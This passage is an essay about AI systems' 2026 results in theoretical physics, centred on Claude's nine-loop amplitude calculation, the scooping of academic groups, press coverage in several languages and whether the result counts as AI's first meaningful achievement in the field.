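Then He Song's group reported that it had also reached nine loops. Dixon joked that people seemed to enjoy telling him they had done it, and that a machine had scooped him first, then humans and a machine together. He called it a big win that language models can carry out complicated recipes and organize a calculation. He expected to be more deeply affected when the models start proposing new physical principles before people do.

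Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist who works with Dixon on the neural networks, sounded less relaxed. He posted on X that he had just found out Anthropic had scooped his group and was still taking it in. He said he wasn't very surprised, but wished the group had had the time and resources to work on the problem. Time was probably scarcer than money for computing, which can't have been the main obstacle because Claude's two calculations cost a few thousand dollars. The group apparently couldn't have used the same model in August, because Anthropic had not yet released it.

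He Song was more concerned with his students. In an interview with 韩 published on 1 October, he insisted that they had helped develop a new method, not merely used AI and existing tools. "What is scarce now is attention, scientific taste and judgment," he said. In the past, even students who reached the frontier early had to spend much of their energy on technical calculations. With AI doing some of that work, he thinks they can move sooner to questions such as why to trust an answer and which of its features to pursue, though they still need solid training in physics and mathematics. He has an interest in making this case, since an announcement like Anthropic's can make a student's work on the same problem look replaceable.

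### Von Hippel's verdict

Von Hippel had expected Claude to be able to follow a recipe of this kind, but he was surprised by how far it went. On 4gravitons, he called the problem "a lot easier" than the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI had tackled, but also a lot cheaper to tackle. He thought the result showed little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs and much more about what a theoretical physicist "with $1000 spare budget" can do now.

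The nine-loop calculation had needed neither much computing power nor a new technique, which suggested that his old field had more easily solvable problems than he had expected. By October he was telling readers that he had no "clear idea of what's possible in the field right now". His uncertainty is a problem for the test, because specialists were supposed to be able to judge its difficulty in advance.

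### Should Anthropic have asked first?

In his question-and-answer post of 25 September, von Hippel also asked himself whether it had been reckless to offer AI companies a problem that other people were working on. He answered that he had written the challenge before OpenAI's announcement about fluid flow. There had already been "a few awkward surprises," he said, but companies still usually talked to an academic first, as OpenAI had done in March for a paper on amplitudes.

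So he was blindsided that Anthropic approached Dixon only afterwards. He felt lucky that Dixon didn't seem angry with him, and thought anger would have been understandable. He asked the company to contact the scientists first next time.

The question was already contentious in mathematics. On 11 September, two weeks before the nine-loop announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration that the aims of AI companies and mathematicians were severely misaligned. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explained that the signatories had skipped a wider consultation because they thought the matter urgent. They complained that companies rushed to announce solutions without leaving time to write them up properly, work out which ideas were new, or cite earlier work.

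The computational biologist Lior Pachter agreed with them about the companies but not about mathematicians. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) argued that a profession whose main goal was understanding would have taken better care of its students and their ideas. He also found it ironic that people who objected to rushed announcements had rushed out their own.

By the medalists' standards, Anthropic behaved fairly well. It waited more than three weeks after telling von Hippel, let Dixon finish his checks, and published an account by someone who knew the earlier work and mentioned the competing group. It did less to help physicists separate new ideas from old ones. Because it did not release Claude's programs, anyone who wants to know exactly how Claude shrank the equations for the form factor has to rely on descriptions.

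None of this addresses von Hippel's complaint, which was about what happened before the calculation. In Anthropic's defense, nobody owns a research problem, and scientists often scoop one another. This problem was also unusually public, since Volovich and von Hippel had both proposed it as a test for AI. Anthropic could also argue that advice from Dixon would have made it impossible to tell how much Claude did without an expert.

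But the company could have told Dixon its plans without taking any advice from him. It would have learned that his group was training networks for the same purpose, and it might have heard about He Song's students. An academic who gets scooped can lose a year's work, which for a student may be most of a thesis, while a company that waits a month loses very little. Rival academic groups also tend to know roughly what the others can do, but nobody outside Anthropic could have known in August what its next model could do. Von Hippel's request therefore seems fair, and meeting it would take little more than an email.

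### Woit and other theorists

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and has criticized string theory for decades, wrote about AI and physics on his blog *Not Even Wrong* on 8 December, after AI had produced a run of major results in pure mathematics. In *The Singularity*, Woit (2026) judged that this one narrow field had reached the "singularity", the long-predicted point at which AI transforms everything. To him, it looked like vast amounts of computer-checkable proof that people can't read, announced through cryptic posts on X.

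Ten weeks after the nine-loop announcement, Woit evidently thought the Singularity had not yet reached his field, since he hoped to finish a paper of his own "before the Singularity hits fundamental theoretical physics". Only partly joking, he foresaw one obstacle, which was that Claude's training has made it too polite to point out that string theory doesn't work. The serious worry is that a model trained on a field's papers and trained to avoid giving offense may repeat the field's consensus. The nine-loop problem could not have exposed this weakness, because physicists agree on how to test an amplitude.

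Some of Woit's readers objected to the word "singularity". The mathematician Yiannis Sakellaridis said that nobody could judge the latest claims in number theory because they had come out without proofs. If they rested largely on existing ideas, he added, AI was still very far from doing research autonomously. Another reader wanted to reserve the word for AI that improves itself without help. Woit replied that intelligence is not one thing, and guessed that different fields would fare very differently, "often with no singularity, but instead a fizzle".

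Theorists who use AI every day were more impressed by what it can already do. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, built with colleagues. They collected unpublished results from physicists, so that no model could have memorized the answers. Each problem would take a leading specialist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90 percent of the 50 problems. When the researchers showed it the official solutions to the ones it had missed, its replies pointed to errors in those solutions and were right in every case but one. It finished with 49 out of 50, at a cost of less than $3 per correct answer.

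One of the faulty solutions came from Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who now has Astra check one of his old papers for errors each day. Juan Maldacena, one of the best-known living theorists, told Kagan-Kans that physicists increasingly use AI for "calculations that in the past were maybe too long", a description that fits the nine-loop amplitude well.

Physicists can check the answers to both Raju's problems and von Hippel's. 任平生 (2026) divides physics along this line in a long Chinese article of 4 December, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*. AI is quickly taking over calculations whose answers can be clearly checked, but in quantum gravity the experiments that could decide between theories are far beyond present technology. An AI can produce any number of consistent theories there, and nobody can tell which is true. This seems a better guide to where AI will struggle next than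 Woit's remark about politeness, since a blunter model would still have no experiment to test its theories.

任平生 also reports a drawback that He Song leaves out of his optimistic account. Young physicists used to develop intuition and judgment by doing long calculations, and doctoral students now worry about their prospects. Raju has stopped taking new students for now. He and He Song agree that AI can do much of a student's traditional work, but they disagree about whether to recruit students now. Nobody yet knows whether a student who skips most of the calculations can learn to judge the results.

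### Newspapers and portals

Chinese outlets covered the nine-loop result quickly and at length. 新智元 published its report on 26 September, 金融界 on the 28th and *Science and Technology Daily* on the 29th, and 韩's interview appeared on 1 October. One attraction was the name of the Chinese-born physicist Chen Ning Yang. In its headline, 新智元 described the problem as based on Yang's theory. That is only loosely true, because in the 1970s other physicists added the supersymmetry that defines the N=4 version.

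The clearest mistake is in *Science and Technology Daily*. In a comment printed below the article, the chief editor says that Claude broke a record that had stood for twelve years. The article, by 张梦然, has the dates right. Physicists took twelve years to get from three loops to eight, and the eight-loop record was only three years old. The mistake makes the field look stuck for a decade, when it had been advancing by a loop every two or three years. The comment correctly stresses that Claude discovered no new physics.

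张梦然 and 金融界 both write that Claude surpassed a human record of eight loops. That was true when Claude finished in August, but 新智元 pointed out that He Song's group in China had posted its nine-loop symbol before Claude's result was announced.

Other claims were too grand. 新智元 and 金融界 say, in nearly the same words, that any higher-order calculation in Yang-Mills theory tests the limits of the human brain, but physicists have software that does one-loop calculations in QCD, which is a Yang-Mills theory, more or less automatically. 新智元 also compares Claude's result to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, when a machine mastered something people had thought required human intuition. But von Hippel had chosen his problem because researchers knew in principle how to solve it.

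金融界's report carries a notice that an AI generated it from third-party data and a warning that it is not investment advice. The report gets the cost and the basic facts right but leaves out He Song's group.

In Turkey, Sabah's *Yapay zeka teorik fizikte ilk anlamlı başarısına imza attı* (2026) reported the science writer Ethan Siegel's claim that this was AI's first meaningful achievement in theoretical physics. It described the nine-loop calculation as beyond human ability, although He Song's group had already obtained most of the same answer. Antipov's Russian report was more careful, and its headline described the problem as beyond the *previous* limit of human calculations.

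Readers who saw only the other reports could easily have concluded that Claude had done in days what people could not do at all. Han's article corrects that impression best, because it explains the difference between a symbol and a complete function and quotes a physicist who had done the calculation himself.

### Other people's breakthroughs

Some readers of the guest post concluded that they could do the same. They sent von Hippel discoveries they had made with AI, often ones that journals had refused to acknowledge. He answered all of them in one post on 4gravitons on 16 October, *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (2026).

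Von Hippel meant the title literally. He explained that scientists are narrow specialists, so for any good idea only a few people can evaluate it, and they write the papers on the subject. Someone who had read those papers would know whom to contact, so a person who writes to von Hippel instead probably hasn't read them and is more likely to have been convinced by nonsense.

To illustrate how strong this evidence could be, suppose that 10 out of 1,000 claimed breakthroughs are correct, and that nine of those go to a suitable specialist and one goes to von Hippel. If half of the 990 wrong ones also go to him, he receives 496 claims, of which one is correct. A claim sent to him then has about a 1 in 500 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 100 for all the claims together.

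Von Hippel added that he no longer follows even his old field closely enough to check a result in detail. As a journalist, he also isn't supposed to judge results on his own. His editors won't publish a story unless he finds an independent expert who will speak well of the result. He therefore told readers to convince a specialist first and then contact him together.

Finally, he drew on his own experience as an academic. For years he had told himself that not enjoying papers and talks was just part of the job, until he realized that his "superficial desire to be a physicist" didn't justify doing that job. He advised people who are good at using AI to apply it to a subject whose technical literature they like to read and can understand without the AI's help.

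## Was it AI's first meaningful achievement in theoretical physics?

According to the Turkish newspaper Sabah, the science writer Ethan Siegel called the nine-loop amplitude AI's first meaningful achievement in theoretical physics. By then, physicists had already published several results obtained with AI, and in February 2026 one of them made nearly the same claim about a different gluon calculation. Whether Siegel is right depends mostly on what counts as "meaningful".

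In his August challenge on 4gravitons, von Hippel used "something meaningful" to mean solving one of the big outstanding problems of his old field, scattering amplitudes. He had named the nine-loop amplitude in advance as something that would count, so by that standard it was the first meaningful achievement almost by definition. But scattering amplitudes are a small part of theoretical physics.

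In an older Big Think column, *Could Artificial Intelligence Solve The Problems Einstein Couldn’t?*, Siegel expected AI to find signals in huge sets of data where people wouldn't know to look. The nine-loop calculation is not an achievement of that kind, because Claude had no measurements to search.

### Networks that guess coefficients

Dixon and his collaborators had been using AI on closely related functions since 2024. That year, Tianji Cai, Dixon, Cranmer and others published *Transforming the Bootstrap*, in which they trained transformers on the symbol of the three-gluon form factor. The problem suits AI because the symbol already resembles a text and because, as Dixon points out in *AI for Theory Data* (2026), a proposed answer is much easier to test than to find.

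In one experiment, the physicists trained a network on some of the words at a given loop order and had it predict the coefficients of the rest. In another, they removed two letters from a word in every possible way and had the network predict the word's coefficient using only the coefficients of the resulting shorter words, which belong to the loop order below. A six-loop word has twelve letters, so the network was given 66 coefficients. The network was right more than 98 percent of the time in both experiments.

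An accuracy of 98 percent is far too low for an amplitude. The seven-loop form factor has about 93 million words, so a 2 percent error rate would leave nearly two million coefficients wrong. The success with struck-out letters was more interesting, because it suggested that an unknown rule connects each loop order to the one before. In 2025 the group looked for such rules in the data and found many families of words whose coefficients follow formulas that should hold at every loop order. This was useful, but the networks had not yet produced an amplitude physicists didn't already have.

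### A new formula for gluons

The rival claim concerns the paper *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Textbooks teach that a tree amplitude vanishes if all the gluons but one have the same helicity. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and his collaborators found an exception. The usual argument fails when the momenta line up in a special way, which is possible only if they are complex numbers or if spacetime has two dimensions of time.

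The physicists worked out the amplitude by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions soon became too long for them to see a pattern, and they were stuck for months. *AI Making Theoretical Physics Breakthroughs* (Krohn, 2026) reports that they then turned to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which reduced a 32-variable expression to a single line. It then proposed a formula for any number of gluons, which its output labeled the "obvious generalization". A more powerful internal model produced a proof after 12 hours. According to Harvard (2026), the group spent another week taking the solution apart, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. In the same article, one of the physicists calls the result the "first significant discovery" of its kind.

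In one respect, this is a better candidate than the nine-loop amplitude. Nobody had published a method for finding the formula, and guessing a general rule from a few examples is closer to what most people mean by a discovery than using the bootstrap to calculate the next loop.

The other AI also had more help than Claude, which worked from a one-sentence prompt. As Krohn points out in the SuperDataScience transcript, the physicists defined the problem, supplied the first cases and checked the answer. They were also among the leading specialists on the subject. The formula covers only tree-level amplitudes, in a setting that no experiment can reach.

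Von Hippel had written about OpenAI's amplitudes work in March, so he presumably had it in mind when he dismissed the "student-level results" of the months before his challenge. The label seems harsh for a formula that experienced specialists had failed to find. It is fairer to say that few people had been waiting for the formula, whereas amplitudes specialists had wanted the ninth loop since 2023.

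### A calculation about real collisions

Matthew Schwartz worked on a problem closer to experiment. In *Vibe physics*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, he describes using Claude Opus 4.5 to improve a QCD prediction for collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, positrons. These collisions can produce a spray of particles, whose shape physicists describe with a number called the C-parameter. It is 0 for two narrow jets in opposite directions and 1 for a perfectly round spray.

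With only three particles in the spray, the C-parameter can't exceed ¾, so the simplest prediction stops abruptly there. Sprays with more particles can exceed that value. Near this edge, called the Sudakov shoulder, each further loop adds large logarithms, so using only the first few terms of the series gives nonsense. Physicists have to add up the largest terms from every loop order instead.

Schwartz picked this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and would therefore notice mistakes. The work took two weeks instead of the year he would have expected. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI’s Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics* mentions more than 110 drafts in seven stages and says Claude kept its notes in linked text files so that it could find earlier steps. Schwartz's expertise was essential throughout. He thought the paper might be the most important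 he had written, "not for the physics, but for the method".

His result tells us more about nature than the nine-loop amplitude does, because it is a prediction in QCD, the theory of the strong force. But it is much weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. Six months and several models later, Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma only had to ask for progress reports, though their problem was also easier to check along the way.

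### Candidates outside particle physics

Siegel's claim covers all of theoretical physics, which makes it harder to defend. In 2025 Weiguo Yin, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, published an exact solution for a chain of magnet-like sites whose interactions conflict. An OpenAI model solved the case in which each site has three possible states, and Yin extended the solution to any number of states.

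*Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery* (Woodruff, 2026) reports a result about cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. A vibrating loop of string would give off gravitational waves, and the problem was to find an exact formula for the power emitted at each frequency. Earlier attempts with AI had produced only approximations for special cases. The new system combined Google's Gemini Deep Think with a program that explored many lines of derivation and checked the proposed formulas against numerical values. It found six ways to evaluate the central integral.

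The strongest of these candidates involves jamming, in which loose grains lock into a rigid pile. In 2014, Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and four colleagues found an unexplained mathematical relationship in the theory of jamming. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* recounts how Parisi and Francesco Zamponi solved the problem with Claude's help. The headline of Skuse (2026), *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math*, quotes a physicist as saying the episode "significantly shifted my perspective on what these models can achieve in theoretical physics".

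That was in July, a month before Claude reached nine loops. Experts had tried for ten years to explain the relationship, and jamming happens in real materials, so the result can't be dismissed as too easy or too far from nature to be meaningful. Parisi and Zamponi did share the work with Claude, so Siegel's claim becomes much more plausible if "AI's achievement" means one that AI reached without expert help, but that is a different claim.

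### Fifteen million dollars or a thousand

Even with this restriction, Claude's result has a competitor from the same weeks, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published it on 8 September, after Claude had finished the amplitude but before Anthropic announced the amplitude. The machine-checked proof shows that, in these equations, a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite in a finite time.

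The equations come from physics, but whether a fluid's speed can become infinite in them is a mathematical question. Real fluids are made of molecules, and the equations stop describing them long before any speed becomes infinite. The nine-loop amplitude isn't about nature either, so it would be odd to count only one of the two results as theoretical physics for that reason. OpenAI's result addresses a far more famous problem.

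Von Hippel, writing on 4gravitons, compared Claude's result with OpenAI's mainly by price. By his figures, the $15 million behind OpenAI's result would pay for 15,000 calculations like Claude's. The low cost is a good reason to call the nine-loop amplitude meaningful, because it affects who can afford such work, but it has little to do with how deep the result is.

It is no clearer who deserves credit for the expensive result. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, says OpenAI's agents ran for 88 hours and asks "what actually counts as an AI discovery?", since the agents built on years of human research and OpenAI was accused of drawing on a rival's unpublished ideas. Claude's use of earlier work is easier to trace because the papers it followed are public.

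### How quickly other results followed

On 1 October, six days after the nine-loop announcement, Schwartz released BootLoops, the toolkit for exact calculations that he had built with Claude. 新浪网's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026) reports that he used Claude to tackle 36 problems in 18 fields over three months. The toolkit worked in so many fields because, as Schwartz found, very different sciences use similar calculations, but specialists still had to direct it to questions that mattered to them.

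Suvrat Raju's test of unpublished problems shows how fast the models were improving. In the spring, a leading model came close to solving the first problem he tried but failed. Kagan-Kans reports that by September the best models could solve about 60 percent of the collection. GPT-6 Astra then solved 49 of the 50 finished problems, each after a single human prompt.

Astra's score rose when the physicists corrected their own solutions, because five of the roughly six problems it had apparently missed had wrong answers in the key. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90 percent, and a higher score would mean that it had repeated some of the specialists' mistakes. Developers of physics benchmarks therefore have to recheck the answers whenever a model scores near the top. Raju will not make a second version, because he thinks the test has reached "the ceiling of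 well-defined calculations that people can do".

Physicists have seen similar changes in their own work. One reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken 10 hours to recreate the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. According to 任平生, submissions to the main online archive of high-energy theory rose by about 30 percent in the first ten months of 2026, while in the previous twenty years they had never grown by more than 8 percent in a year. These figures don't show how many of the papers contain an important idea.

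Later in the autumn, OpenAI proved that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. Physicists had used such theories for decades without proof that their calculations approximate an exact, consistent theory. The 1,147-page proof settles half of another million-dollar problem. The other half, explaining why the lightest particle in the theory has mass, remains open. Von Hippel recounts on 4gravitons that OpenAI again finished ahead of people working on the same problem, including Ethan Sussman and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge.

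This proof is a much greater mathematical achievement than the nine-loop amplitude. Physicists were less excited because, as Steed (2026) notes in *数学已被 AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, they already took the theory's existence for granted. He puts physics 6 to 12 months behind mathematics and notes that AI had made no generally recognized major discovery in physics by the end of November. So if Siegel meant a discovery that changes what physicists believe about the world, the first one may still be to come.

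### Calculation and discovery

Most physicists who downplay results like Claude's accept that AI calculates well. They argue that a physicist also has to choose the question and find out whether the answer matches nature.

Astronomy has an example of the difference. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unseen planet could explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position. He later proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades and found nothing, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier's reasoning was much the same in both cases, and only observation could show that he was right about Neptune and wrong about the planet near the Sun.

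An AI that calculated perfectly could likewise have listed several explanations for Mercury's orbit, but it would have needed telescope observations to rule out an extra planet. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) treats this need for observation as the main difference between physics and mathematics, where a proof is enough. Steed mentions researchers who have already used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, a field where no such test is yet feasible.

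Still, calculation mattered more in this example than the argument implies. Le Verrier found Neptune by calculating, and without a precise calculation of Mercury's orbit, nobody would have known there was anything to explain. Physicists who can calculate in days what used to take years will notice more discrepancies like Mercury's. Faster calculation can therefore lead to discoveries even if the AI never proposes one.

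AI has also done less well with experimental physics. *AI Is Bad at Physics*, a post by the blogger fessus, discusses a Peking University study in which AI agents tried to reproduce the numerical results of experimental physics papers. The agents could answer questions about the methods, but they made small mistakes in data analysis and simulation and did not fully reproduce the numbers in any paper. They used models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the difficulty makes sense, because a slightly wrong assumption about a detector can still give a believable number, whereas a wrong coefficient in an amplitude usually breaks a symmetry or a known limit.

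The ability to choose questions is harder to test. Looking back on his project with Opus 4.5, Schwartz summed up what he thought language models lacked in one word, "Taste", and in November researchers quoted in Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* said the same of the newest models. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) made the related point that people gave OpenAI's machines both the math problems and the history of earlier attempts.

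That is true of Claude's amplitude too, but it also describes much of human research. Students usually get their first problem from an adviser and learn its history from the literature, and solving it still counts as an achievement. Taste is also difficult to define. A physicist may choose well because of good judgment, or because the question happened to work out, and outsiders often can't tell which until years later. A few months of results are too little evidence to conclude that AI can't acquire taste.

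An earlier reformulation of the planar theory suggests a possible test. In 2013 Nima Arkani-Hamed and Jaroslav Trnka introduced the amplituhedron, a geometric object from which physicists can read off the theory's integrands without starting from particles that meet at points in space and time. In *AI for Theory Data*, Dixon asks whether AI could find other reformulations like this, perhaps ones that also point beyond the known particles. Physicists would readily call an AI's work meaningful if it gave them such a new way of thinking about the theory.

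### How strong is Siegel's claim?

The best case for Siegel's view starts with the fact that physicists had identified the ninth loop as a worthwhile goal before Claude started, so nobody can say that Anthropic chose an easy result afterwards and declared it important. Claude delivered the complete function with hardly any expert guidance, and the leading specialist confirmed it. None of the earlier candidates has all of these features. Strominger's group and Parisi and Zamponi knew their subjects extremely well and worked closely with the AI, Schwartz supervised a calculation he could have done alone, and Cai's networks reproduced known coefficients.

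The strongest argument against his view is that these features describe how Claude worked rather than what physicists learned. They learned more from the gluon formula, which contradicted a textbook rule, and from the explanation of a relationship in jamming that had puzzled experts for a decade. The nine-loop amplitude has the form physicists expected, in a theory that doesn't describe the real world, and three people in Beijing obtained most of it at the same time.

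The case against the claim seems stronger if "first" means first in all of theoretical physics. The jamming result alone refutes it, unless an achievement counts only when the AI worked without experts. Siegel could more easily defend the narrower claim that no AI had previously extended an established research program in theoretical physics with so little help. Even that claim depends on Anthropic's account of the run, since Woodruff also describes the cosmic-string solution as autonomous.
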